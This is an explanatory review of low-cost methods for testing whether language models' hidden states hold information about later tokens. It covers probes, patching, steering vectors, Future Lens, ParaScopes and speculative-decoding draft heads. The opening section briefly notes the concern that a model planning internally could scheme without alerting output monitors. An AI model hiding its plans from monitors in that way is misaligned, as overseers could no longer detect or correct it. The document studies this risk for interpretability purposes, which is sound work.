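# Low-cost tests for whether a language model's hidden states carry information about later tokens

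## What it means for a hidden state to carry information about later tokens

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are the units of text the model processes and produces, such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, and line breaks. The model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the end of the text before running again. Developers first train the model on this same prediction task, scoring its predictions of each next token in existing text. One might therefore expect the model's internal state at a given token to hold little beyond what it needs to predict the next one.

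Lookahead is the presence, in the hidden state at one position, of information about tokens beyond the next one. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Future Lens* that a single hidden state is often enough to predict tokens two or more steps ahead. Researchers disagree about how much lookahead there is and whether any of it should be called "planning". The question matters in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its output.

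The most detailed tools for studying this take a lot of compute. Anthropic's study of rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a sparse set of interpretable features. Training one for even a modest model takes days on a top-end GPU, according to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Researchers are therefore interested in tests that need only ordinary runs of the model, plus perhaps a small auxiliary model or a few gradients.

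### Hidden states and the two routes forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the input $x_1, \dots, x_T$ into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, the vector has 5,376 entries and the stack has 62 layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its result back in, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The hidden state $h_i^\ell$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and it can therefore contain leftovers from earlier layers. The model computes its probabilities for $x_{i+1}$ from $h_i^L$, the hidden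 state after the last layer.

Layers have two parts. One of them, the MLP, works on each position separately. The other consists of attention heads, and their job is to move information: a head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. In a language model attention is causal, meaning that a position receives information only from itself and from earlier positions. Following Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, with slightly different symbols, one can write a whole layer as

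$$h_i^{\ell} = f_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right).$$

The formula for $h_i^\ell$ uses only the first $i$ tokens, so any information it carries about later tokens is a forecast based on those tokens. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the prompt determines the entire continuation, and the forecast could in principle be perfect. If the model samples at random, $h_i^\ell$ can at most indicate which continuations are more likely.

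Changing $h_i^\ell$ can change a later token in only two ways. On the attention route, attention heads carry the altered information from position $i$ to a later position, either directly or through positions in between. On the text route, the change alters the model's prediction at position $i$, so the model outputs a different $x_{i+1}$ and generates the tokens after it from different text.

Either route, attention or text, can be blocked. No attention head reads the final layer's state $h_i^L$, because no layer follows it, so that state can affect later tokens only through the token it produces. A probe may well find information about later tokens in that state, but attention can't use it. Fixing the intervening tokens blocks the text route. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues transplant a state into an unrelated prompt and then feed in the original continuation token by token, regardless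 of what the altered model would have written.

### The couplet

For example, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give the model a short instruction and the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A good completion is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The design comes from the Anthropic study, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit".

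Rhyme is convenient because it constrains a word whose position is known in advance while leaving the next few words fairly free. In Ma and Rui's data, the rhyming word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, so predicting it from the line break means predicting well beyond the next token.

Two positions matter. At the last word, the input token is "fright" itself. Its hidden state contains the sound of "fright" for the dull reason that the word is there, and anyone who knows English rhymes could forecast "-ight" from it without the model having looked ahead at all. The newline is more interesting. A line break has no sound, so anything about "-ight" in its hidden state must have arrived by attention, and this is the last state the model computes before the second line begins. (Tokenisation blurs the picture a little. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as two tokens, while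 the Qwen and Llama models merge them into one.)

But the model predicts "night" from the position of the preceding word, "the", where an attention head can attend directly to "fright" without using the newline state. Finding the rhyme in the newline state therefore doesn't show whether the model uses that state to produce the rhyme.

### Three claims

When people say that $h_i$ carries information about a later token $x_{i+k}$, with $k \ge 2$, they may mean any of the following (we omit the layer index where it makes no difference).

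1. The decodability claim: a separate reader can predict $x_{i+k}$ from $h_i$ better than it could by guessing common tokens.
2. The causal claim: replacing $h_i$ with a different state changes $x_{i+k}$.
3. The purpose claim: $h_i$ holds features that the model computes because they help at $i+k$, and not because they help predict $x_{i+1}$.

An invented language shows how they can differ. Every text in it has four tokens. The first is A or B, the second is a dash, and the fourth repeats the first in lower case. The example concerns $h_2$, the hidden state at the dash. The model predicts $x_3$ from $h_2$ and $x_4$ from $h_3$.

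Suppose each text starts with A or B, followed by two dashes and then the same letter in lowercase. Suppose also that one attention head copies the first letter into $h_2$, but the head that predicts $x_4$ attends directly to position 1. A probe on $h_2$ will then predict $x_4$ without error. But if we replace $h_2$ in an A text with $h_2$ from a B text, the model still writes "a". So $x_4$ can be decoded from $h_2$ even though $h_2$ has no causal effect on the model's prediction of $x_4$.

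If we change the language so that $x_3$ is a plus sign after A and a minus sign after B, the model needs the letter at position 2 just to predict $x_3$. Replacing the A state with the B state makes the model write a minus sign, and if it chooses the last letter based on the sign, it then writes "b". The causal claim then holds by the text route. But the need to predict $x_3$ fully explains why the letter was in $h_2$, so this case doesn't support the purpose claim.

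The purpose claim holds in a version of the example where the dash is constant again and each head can see only one position back. The letter in $h_2$ does not help predict $x_3$, but the model cannot predict $x_4$ without it. If training puts the letter in $h_2$, it does so because the letter helps predict $x_4$.

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of four open models to predict the type of upcoming events in the models' stories. Gemma's states gave the best predictions, but pushing them along the direction the probe had found did not steer Gemma's stories, while the same procedure did steer OLMo's. This is weak evidence that Gemma's states contain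 a decodable forecast that the model does not use, because the comparison rested on a pilot with 30 stories per condition, and a push in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer would also fail.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) similarly distinguishes future-directed content, the computation that builds it and its causal guidance of a choice, and requires separate evidence for each. These distinctions cover what happens inside a trained model, but not why training produced the content, which is what the purpose claim is about.

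The three claims get harder to establish as one goes down the list, but a harder claim does not always imply the easier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a numerical task that illustrates this. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$. When the switch is off, the right answer is $x_n$. When it is on, which happens with probability $p$, the right answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs. The model therefore has no use for $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ but may need it at the next ten positions. Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on this task and found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the state at position $n$ after the first layer. This is a very clear case of the purpose claim. But with $p = 0.01$ the switch stays off for all ten following positions about 90% of the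 time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$), and in those cases replacing the stored sine would change nothing. The purpose claim can hold even when the causal claim fails for these inputs, because it concerns what helps on average over the training data.

### Where planning fits

People who use the word "planning" usually mean more than the causal claim. Hanna and Ameisen require that a representation of the coming word both cause that word and shape the text leading up to it. "The capital of Texas is Austin" fails their test. The state at "Texas" may already contain "Austin", and deleting it there may stop the model from saying "Austin" later, but the model would produce "is" either way. Of the two routes, the influence runs only through attention, and they do not count that as planning. Maar and colleagues similarly divide planning into a forward part that forms a representation of the goal and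 a backward part that uses it to choose the words in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a formal criterion that subtracting the feature for a future token must change the next token and at least one more token before the planned one.

This requirement conflicts with the purpose claim. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a capable model continues with "an accountant", and it must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen count this as simple planning, with evidence from interventions in the Qwen-3 models. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a probe on late-layer states just before the article had the word after it among its top five guesses around 90% of the time. But the model needs information about that word to choose the next token,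 so detecting it doesn't support the purpose claim. Two researchers who both say "lookahead" may therefore be looking for nearly opposite things, since a case can pass the strictest test for planning and still fail the strictest test for purpose.

### Why next-token training could produce this at all

Training can shape a hidden state to help predict later tokens, even though the prediction at each position is scored only on the next token. In training, the model processes a whole text at once and makes a prediction at every position, and the weights are adjusted to reduce the sum of all the errors. The prediction at a later position depends, through attention, on the states at earlier ones. An error there therefore produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the weights, that passes back through the computation of those earlier states. If an adjustment leaves $h_i$ no better for predicting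 $x_{i+1}$ but improves a prediction five tokens later, the sum goes down and training favours the adjustment.

Wu and colleagues call the result of this pressure pre-caching, in which the model computes features at one position that are useful only at later ones. Under their rival hypothesis, breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token happen to be the ones later positions need, and were not computed for later use. Rofin and colleagues add another source. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position will also appear at positions where it isn't. The copied letter in the first version of the four-token language could have got there this way.

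All of these gradients travel through attention or the shared weights. None travels through the text route, because the training text is fixed and training doesn't reward the model for writing a word that would make its own later predictions easier. Later stages of training that reward whole responses can do so. A model trained only on next tokens may still take a coming rhyme into account when it chooses the words before it. Human poets pick their words to lead up to the rhyme, so a model that anticipates "-ight" should predict "dawn" somewhat better than one that does not. Predicting the next token is therefore itself a reason for the model to have the rhyme ready early in the line, which makes the purpose claim hard to prove for couplets.

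### The tools and their cost

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a frozen language model's hidden states. It provides evidence only about the decodability claim. Ma and Rui's probes multiply the newline state by a learned matrix, add a learned vector and turn the result into probabilities for each possible rhyming token. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200.

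Activation patching tests the causal claim. It uses two prompts that differ only in the thing being tested, such as a first line that ends in "fright" in the clean run and "fear" in the corrupt run. The researcher saves a hidden state from the corrupt run, substitutes it for the state at the same layer and position in the clean run, and lets the model continue writing. One of Ma and Rui's patches at the last word produced "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though the prompt contained "fright". If a patch at the newline also changes the rhyme in this way, the newline is a planning site, a position where patching the state changes a token several steps later.

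A steering vector is built from averages over many runs instead of a single donor run. The researcher takes the mean state at a given layer and position over many prompts with one rhyme, subtracts the mean over many prompts with another, and adds the difference, often scaled up a little, to the state in a new run. In an example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma2 9B completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards "-ight" at a single position, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The wording changes well before the rhyming word, as we would expect if the model chose earlier words to lead to a planned rhyme.

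The compute a test needs can be measured in forward-pass equivalents, where one equivalent is the compute of one run of the model over the prompt. By convention, a backward pass, which computes gradients through the model, counts as two. Patching one state in the "fright" and "fear" pair then takes three equivalents, for the clean run, the corrupt run and the patched run, and someone also has to write the second line. Each further layer or position adds another run, so a full patching sweep takes a lot of compute. Ma and Rui's probes needed about 1,200 runs before they could produce any result, but each run yields the states at every layer and position of its prompt, so the same runs can be reused for any number of probes. Their steering vectors took 1,000 runs to compute, before any testing. A forward and a backward pass together also take three equivalents, and they give the sensitivity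 of one chosen output to every hidden state in the run.

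## The view that a readable future is evidence of lookahead

The simplest argument for lookahead relies only on the decodability claim. If a reader, meaning any separate procedure that turns states into predictions, can use one hidden state to predict later tokens better than guessing would, the extra information must have come from that state. This argument doesn't settle the causal or purpose claims.

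Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) illustrate this view on the *Future Lens* web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, with a model that has just read "Marty McFly from". Their method recovers "Back to the Future" from the single hidden state at "from", and they conclude that the model "already knows that it wants to say" the title.

In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) turn the argument into a definition, the Decodability Hypothesis. Planning at a given scale, such as the paragraph, "exists if information about scale-X content is decodable from activations" before the model generates that content. They like this definition because anyone can test it without settling how the model works inside. It is also very permissive. "The capital of Texas is Austin", which fails Hanna and Ameisen's test for planning, would pass if "Austin" were decodable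 from the hidden state at "Texas".

Pochinkov and colleagues concede two weaknesses. A powerful enough reader might infer a plan from correlations even when the state holds none, so control experiments are needed to test what readers learn by themselves. A reader can also miss a plan that is there, so every score below is a lower bound on what the state contains.

### The four readers of Future Lens

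*Future Lens* introduced the method. Two earlier tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, decode a model's developing guess about the next token from its intermediate layers. Pal and colleagues applied the same idea to tokens beyond the next one, and knew of no earlier work that had tried to decode them from a single hidden state. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, hidden states of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. They took their texts from the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J.

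Their running example is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New". The readers are meant to recover "York" and "City" from that same state.

The first reader is a linear map from the state to the vocabulary. It works much like Ma and Rui's rhyme probes, but gives a probability to every possible token:

$$\hat{y}_{i+k} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{\ell,k}\, h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

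Here $\hat{y}_{i+k}$ is the reader's estimate of the probabilities that GPT-J will assign to the token at position $i+k$. Each pair of layer $\ell$ and distance $k$, from one to four, needs its own matrix, which makes 112 matrices of about 206 million numbers each.

The second reader is also linear, but it predicts a hidden state instead of a token. GPT-J will choose $x_{i+k}$ from its final-layer state one position earlier, so the reader estimates that state:

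$$\hat{h}_{i+k-1}^{L} = A_{\ell,k}\, h_i^{\ell}$$

GPT-J's own output layer then converts the estimate into token probabilities. The matrix is about twelve times smaller than the first reader's, because it doesn't have to learn the vocabulary from scratch. (The Jacobian lens is a later readout that builds a linear map from averaged gradients instead of fitting one.)

The third reader transplants a hidden state into a fixed prompt. Pal and colleagues run GPT-J on a generic phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", followed by an opening quotation mark. At layer $\ell$ they replace the state at the phrase's last token with the state from "in", then run the layers above. To test for "York", they append "New" to the phrase and check what GPT-J predicts next. Nothing in the phrase concerns New York, so a preference for "York" must come from the transplanted state or from the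 word "New".

A transplant may fail only because the phrase was a bad one. The fourth reader therefore replaces the phrase with a learned prompt, ten vectors that don't correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to make the predictions after the transplant match those GPT-J made in the original context, while GPT-J itself stays frozen. Each layer gets its own ten vectors. Pal and colleagues trained them to recover the token two steps ahead, then used the same vectors for the other distances. Vectors trained for a longer distance worked poorly at two steps.

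### What the four readers recovered

Pal and colleagues tested the readers on 1,000 tokens and counted how often each reader's top choice matched GPT-J's output. The table shows this as a percentage for each reader at its best layer.

| Reader | Next token | Two ahead | Three ahead | Four ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a later state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
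| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

At two tokens ahead, the baseline is a bigram table, which guesses each token from a single preceding one using counts from 900,000 documents. It gets 20.1% right. The learned prompt more than doubles that, the linear maps beat it by seven to nine percentage points, and the fixed prompt barely beats it.

The linear maps' guesses were also less plausible. Pal and colleagues measured the surprisal of each method's top choice, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-J gave that token. Higher surprisal means a less plausible guess. Two tokens ahead, the average was 4.5 for the learned prompt and around 14 to 15 for the linear maps.

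Accuracy in the bottom two rows doesn't fall with distance, as it normally would for a forecast, because both prompt readers receive the true intervening tokens. The fixed prompt even improves, from 20.8% to 36.5%. At four tokens ahead, the prompt readers have the transplanted state and three tokens of the actual continuation, which narrow down the fourth a good deal. Only the linear maps had to work from the state alone, and their scores fall by about half between two and four tokens ahead. The 46.9% and the 15.8% in the last column therefore measure different things. There is no bigram baseline beyond two tokens, where it would be most useful for interpreting the prompt readers' scores.

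The learned prompt works best with states from layer 14 of 28, whereas accuracy on the next token peaks at the last layer. Pal and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode the later tokens. They may be right, but part of the decline after layer 14 comes from the method. A transplant at a higher layer leaves fewer layers whose attention heads can carry it to later positions, and a transplant at the last layer can't affect the score at two tokens ahead.

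Accuracy depends heavily on how sure GPT-J is. Pal and colleagues sorted the test cases by the model's confidence in its prediction, and at two tokens ahead the learned prompt scored as follows:

| GPT-J's confidence | Accuracy of the learned prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

They suggest using this to judge when to trust the readout. It is also consistent with the idea that the hidden state can predict only what the text so far has determined.

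Pal and colleagues drew both training and test tokens only from places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. Those places should include a disproportionate number of half-finished words and stock phrases, where one token largely determines the next few. On unselected text, the average would almost certainly be lower than 48.4%. The selection matters less for comparing the readers, since they were all tested on the same tokens. The selection also simplifies the transplants, because the token the experimenters append is both the one in the text and the one the state predicts.

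The scores don't seem to come mostly from names like "New York". Pal and colleagues found that on multi-token names the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, slightly below its overall results. It did better after tokens that begin a new lowercase word (51.9%) than after lowercase fragments inside a word (32.5%). They write that it beat the linear maps after every type of token, but their figures show that it scored 23.3% after uppercase fragments, against 29.2% for the map to the vocabulary. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test cases were of that type, so this exception may well be noise.

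All of this comes from one model, on English text, at distances of up to four tokens.

### From tokens to paragraphs

Exact tokens are a poor target for longer stretches of text, because a hidden state might carry a paragraph's topic without fixing any particular word. A paragraph on migraine triggers, for example, can open in many ways. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore tried to recover the gist of the next paragraph. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write up to a million texts, and collected its hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs.

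Their first reader, the Continuation ParaScope, closely resembles the fixed-prompt transplant. The prompt contains only a marker for the start of a text and a blank line. The researchers overwrite the blank line's states with those from the original run, at every layer at once, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. Unlike Pal and colleagues, they supply none of the true continuation.

The second is a linear map into the space of SONAR, an autoencoder that compresses a passage of text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The map predicts the coming paragraph's vector from the attention and MLP outputs of the last twelve layers at the blank line. SONAR's decoder then turns the predicted vector into text.

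For a baseline, Pochinkov and colleagues gave the model the same empty prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They compared each result with the original using the cosine similarity of text embeddings, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction:

| Text compared with the original paragraph | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Written from the empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
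| Written from the first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Written again from the full context | 0.82 |

So the states at one position tell us about as much about the paragraph as its first five tokens do. This comparison is rough because, as Pochinkov and colleagues point out, embedding models give extra weight to a text's opening.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to grade the results. It rated the SONAR map's output as being in a related subject area or closer 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the transplant and 51% for a model shown ten real tokens. The transplant did better than the SONAR map on details, sharing details and some supporting facts with the original in 15% of cases, compared with 3% for the SONAR map and 17% for a model shown five tokens.

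A paragraph about a poetry conference shows the difference. The original describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The SONAR map produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne. The transplant produced a form letter about a conference, with blanks for the year, the place and the field. The SONAR version has the right subject, but its decoder has to put something where the city goes, and the details it supplied were wrong. Fluent output like this can easily look more informative than the hidden state it was decoded from.

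Pochinkov and colleagues applied the transplant to Gemma-2-9B at positions around the break between two paragraphs on unrelated topics. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They call the model "relatively myopic" on this evidence. But a state from the middle of a sentence, moved into an empty prompt, will tend to make the model finish the sentence, so a plan for the next paragraph could be present without affecting the output. When they put a blank line into the text five tokens early, similarity to the second topic at that point was 0.45. This suggests the model can bring in the coming topic when it reaches a break, though results varied a lot between tokens.

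To find the layers responsible, they used two prompts that each asked for a paragraph on house cleaning and then a second paragraph, which was on polycystic kidney disease in one prompt and monster trucks in the other. They combined the lower layers' states from one run with the upper layers' states from the other and checked which topic the model wrote about. Layers 25 to 35 of 42 made the most difference, somewhat deeper than the midpoint that Pal and colleagues found in GPT-J.

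The method mostly fails for whole documents. A linear map from the state just after the prompt to a SONAR vector of the document's outline got the subject at least moderately right in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. One outline about student loans degenerated into repeating the line "Increased Expenditure". Either the 3B model doesn't plan whole documents, or a linear map can't recover the plan.

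### Properties of a whole response

Probes can reach further ahead when they predict less about the text. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) look for single properties of a response in the states that the model computes from the prompt, before it has written anything. They use only properties that the first token of the response doesn't reveal. In one task, the model continues a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. For a story about a car named Dependable, a typical continuation is "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". The probe has to predict the animal, from four classes, ten words before it appears.

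There were six such targets:

- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal in the story
- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after first explaining itself
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim matches the truth

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. For each target, Dong and colleagues searched over the model's layers and over probe widths from 1 to 1,024, and kept the best combination. They tested four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with their base versions, which had no chat training.

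For length and step count, the probes' predictions on chat models correlated strongly with the true values and clustered around them. On base models the correlation was weaker but still positive. On the other four targets, the probes beat chance for both kinds of model. The classes were balanced, so chance was 25% for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice option and 50% for the other two. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on another, such as training on grade-school maths and testing on competition maths, scores dropped but stayed above chance. Small probes were enough, since performance levelled off at widths between about 8 and 32.

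Dong and colleagues conclude from this that the models plan their responses. The six targets don't support that conclusion equally well. The animal and the chosen option are words that will appear in the text, so predicting them means predicting the output, as in *Future Lens*. Correctness depends on an answer key outside the text, and a probe could predict it from the difficulty of the question, without any information about what the model will write. Length is somewhere in between, because some requests call for longer answers than others.

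Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the targets, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, followed by a stretch of local word-by-word writing and then renewed clarity. But they used probes trained on states at the end of the prompt. States in mid-response may hold the same information in a different format, which would also make accuracy fall there.

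Dong and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own estimates by asking each model to state the length of its answer before giving it. Base models did no better than chance and most chat models did only slightly better, far behind the probes. They infer that the hidden states contain more information about the response than the models can report. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, however, because it checks each estimate against an answer from a different run, whose prompt did not ask for an estimate.

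Probe scores rose with model size within each model family, up to 72 billion parameters, but not across families. Dong and colleagues leave open whether these representations influence what the model writes.

### Draft heads as a large-scale test

Engineers have built readers of this kind on a far larger scale, for a practical purpose. When a model generates text one token at a time, modern hardware spends most of its time waiting on memory. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small drafter guess several tokens, which the large model checks in a single run. The model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. At temperature zero, the model always outputs its top choice and accepts only guesses that match it, so the number of accepted guesses is a count of correct predictions of the model's future output.

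The earliest drafters were separate small language models, according to *SpecForge* (2026). Later designs draft from the large model's own hidden states. In Medusa, several heads attached to the final layer each predict one future token independently. These heads resemble the first reader in *Future Lens*. The model itself supplies the next token, so the heads' predictions start two tokens ahead of the state they read.

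In *LK Losses* (2026), Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues trained three kinds of drafter on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the drafters can be compared directly. The usual measure is acceptance length, which *Attention Drift* (2026) defines as the average number of drafted tokens that the model accepts per round. Samarin and colleagues also count the token that the model always produces itself. The table excludes that token and gives their results at temperature zero with the standard training objective.

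| Drafter | Guesses per round | Accepted, conversation | Accepted, code | Accepted, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa | 6 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| MLP speculator | 6 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| EAGLE-3 | 7 | 2.75 | 3.82 | 3.50 |

Only Medusa's row bears on single states. Suppose every guess has the same chance $a$ of being right when the ones before it were right. The expected number of accepted guesses is then $a + a^2 + \dots + a^6$, which equals 1.05 when $a$ is about 0.52. The chance probably falls with distance, which would put the first guess above 52% and later ones below it. Pal and colleagues got only 27.5% from a linear map at the same distance, even though Medusa's text wasn't filtered for predictability. The model and the kind of text also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Medusa's heads had vastly more training data, and they read the final-layer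 state, which attention can't carry to later positions.

The other two drafters use more information. The MLP speculator feeds its earlier guesses back in. EAGLE-3, which *Attention Drift* describes as the dominant design of its type in production systems, is a full transformer layer with attention over the whole text. It combines states from three depths of the large model, such as layers 2, 16 and 29 for one model in *Speculative Probing* (2026). The original EAGLE was closer to the second reader of *Future Lens* because it predicts the large model's next hidden state and decodes that with the model's frozen output layer, as *EntMTP* (2026) explains. But it also uses the whole sequence of earlier states and tokens. EAGLE-3's 2.75 accepted guesses are therefore evidence that later tokens can be predicted from the model's states taken together, but they are little evidence of what any one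 state holds.

Even for Medusa, an accepted guess doesn't show that the hidden state provides any information beyond the text. The separate draft models of the first generation used only the text as input, and they also produced accepted guesses.

Results for other models show that the number of accepted guesses depends heavily on the module that reads the hidden states. DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, comes with its own drafting module. Samarin and colleagues trained that module further without changing the model, so the states it reads stayed the same. On maths problems, accepted guesses rose from 2.41 to 4.67 per round. Larger models also do not score consistently higher. On conversation, EAGLE-3 got 3.01 guesses accepted for Llama-3.3-70B, 2.33 for Qwen3-235B and 1.81 for gpt-oss-120b. This may be because a single-layer drafter imitates larger models less accurately.

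DeepSeek-V3 also needs separate treatment because its drafting module was part of the original training. Its developers trained it directly to predict later tokens, so what its states contain is poor evidence about what ordinary next-token training produces. The three drafters for Llama-3.1-8B don't have this problem, because Samarin and colleagues added them to a finished model.

### What each reader needs

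The readers differ widely in what someone has to train before taking the first measurement.

| Reader | What to train | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps (Pal and colleagues) | One matrix per layer and distance | 100,000 tokens |
| Fixed prompt (Pal and colleagues) | Nothing | None |
| Learned prompt (Pal and colleagues) | Ten vectors per layer | 10,000 tokens |
| Continuation ParaScope (Pochinkov and colleagues) | Nothing | None |
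| Map to SONAR (Pochinkov and colleagues) | One linear map | 100,000 samples, ten passes |
| Response probes (Dong and colleagues) | One small network per property and model | 60% of each dataset, plus 20% for choosing layer and width |
| Medusa and EAGLE-3 (Samarin and colleagues) | Six separate heads, or one transformer layer with an output matrix | Responses to 660,000 prompts, ten passes |

For the linear maps, most of the language model's compute goes to collecting hidden states. If each of the 100,000 tokens comes from its own text, this takes 100,000 forward-pass equivalents, which supply the states for all 28 layers. Training the learned prompt requires gradients through GPT-J but takes relatively little compute, because each run covers only about eleven positions (the ten vectors and one appended token), whereas the original contexts average 518 tokens. One pass over 10,000 examples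 takes roughly 640 full-length equivalents per layer, far fewer than the 10,000 runs that may be needed to collect the states.

Draft heads take more compute to train than other readouts, but many deployed models already run them for speed, and another readout can reuse them. *Speculative Probing* attaches monitoring probes to these heads, and *OUTLETS* (2026) uses them to predict response length.

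## The view that lookahead is mostly a by-product of predicting the next token

Probes and draft heads can predict a fair share of later tokens, but they might do just as well on a model that computes everything only to predict the next token. Neighbouring tokens tend to depend on the same facts. A model predicting the word after "The surgeon washed her" can use the fact that the passage is about a hospital, and the same fact will help predict a word five places later. Even if the hidden state contains that fact only because it helps predict the next token, a probe can use it to predict the later word.

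Wu and colleagues call this explanation breadcrumbs. In its strict form, it holds that the features most useful for predicting the next token are also the most useful for predicting later ones. Under the rival hypothesis, pre-caching, the model prepares for later tokens "deliberately", meaning that errors at later positions during training shaped what it computes at earlier ones. Their experiments mostly favour breadcrumbs for small models trained on ordinary text. They find clear pre-caching on two arithmetic tasks, and it seems to matter more in larger language models.

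### The gradient as a sum over pairs of positions

A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but it helps to pretend that each position has its own copy. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy at position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the average error of the prediction made at position $j$. Attention is causal, so $\ell_j$ depends only on the copies $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j$. If all the copies are then set equal to $\theta$, the chain rule gives the gradient of the total error over $n$ positions as

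$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

Each term describes how the error at position $j$ would change if the computation at position $i$ alone changed slightly. When $i = j$, the term trains position $i$ to make its own next-token prediction. When $j > i$, the term trains position $i$ to compute something that helps the prediction at position $j$, and only these terms encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues call them off-diagonal because the full set of terms forms a triangular table with rows $i$ and columns $j$. A text of 64 tokens, the length in most of their experiments, has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, though being more numerous doesn't make the off-diagonal terms' combined effect larger.

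In the version of the four-token language where each head can attend only one position back, storing the letter at position 2 does not help the model predict the third token. Only the gradient term $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ trains the model to store the letter there.

The 2023 forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* and the discussion under it had already noted that gradients flow back through attention connections. One commenter attributed the resulting tension to limited capacity, saying that some intermediate computations serve both the next token and the 20th, so training has to balance the two.

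### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if the computation at each position minimises the loss on that position's own prediction, given what was computed at earlier positions. If each position had a separate copy of the weights, one could build such a model by choosing $\theta_1$ to minimise $\ell_1$, then choosing $\theta_2$ to minimise $\ell_2$ with $\theta_1$ fixed, and so on.

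Shared weights need more care. Minimising $\ell_i$ over one shared $\theta$ would also adjust the earlier positions for the benefit of position $i$, which is pre-caching again. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the earlier positions fixed and vary only the weights at the present one. The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

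where the last argument is the copy that position $i$ uses.

The myopia gap is the error of the best myopic model minus the error of the best ordinary model with the same architecture. It can't be negative, because an ordinary model could have the same weights as the best myopic one. A large gap means that the architecture needs pre-caching to do well on this data. If the gap is small, the architecture could do nearly as well without pre-caching, though a particular model may still do it.

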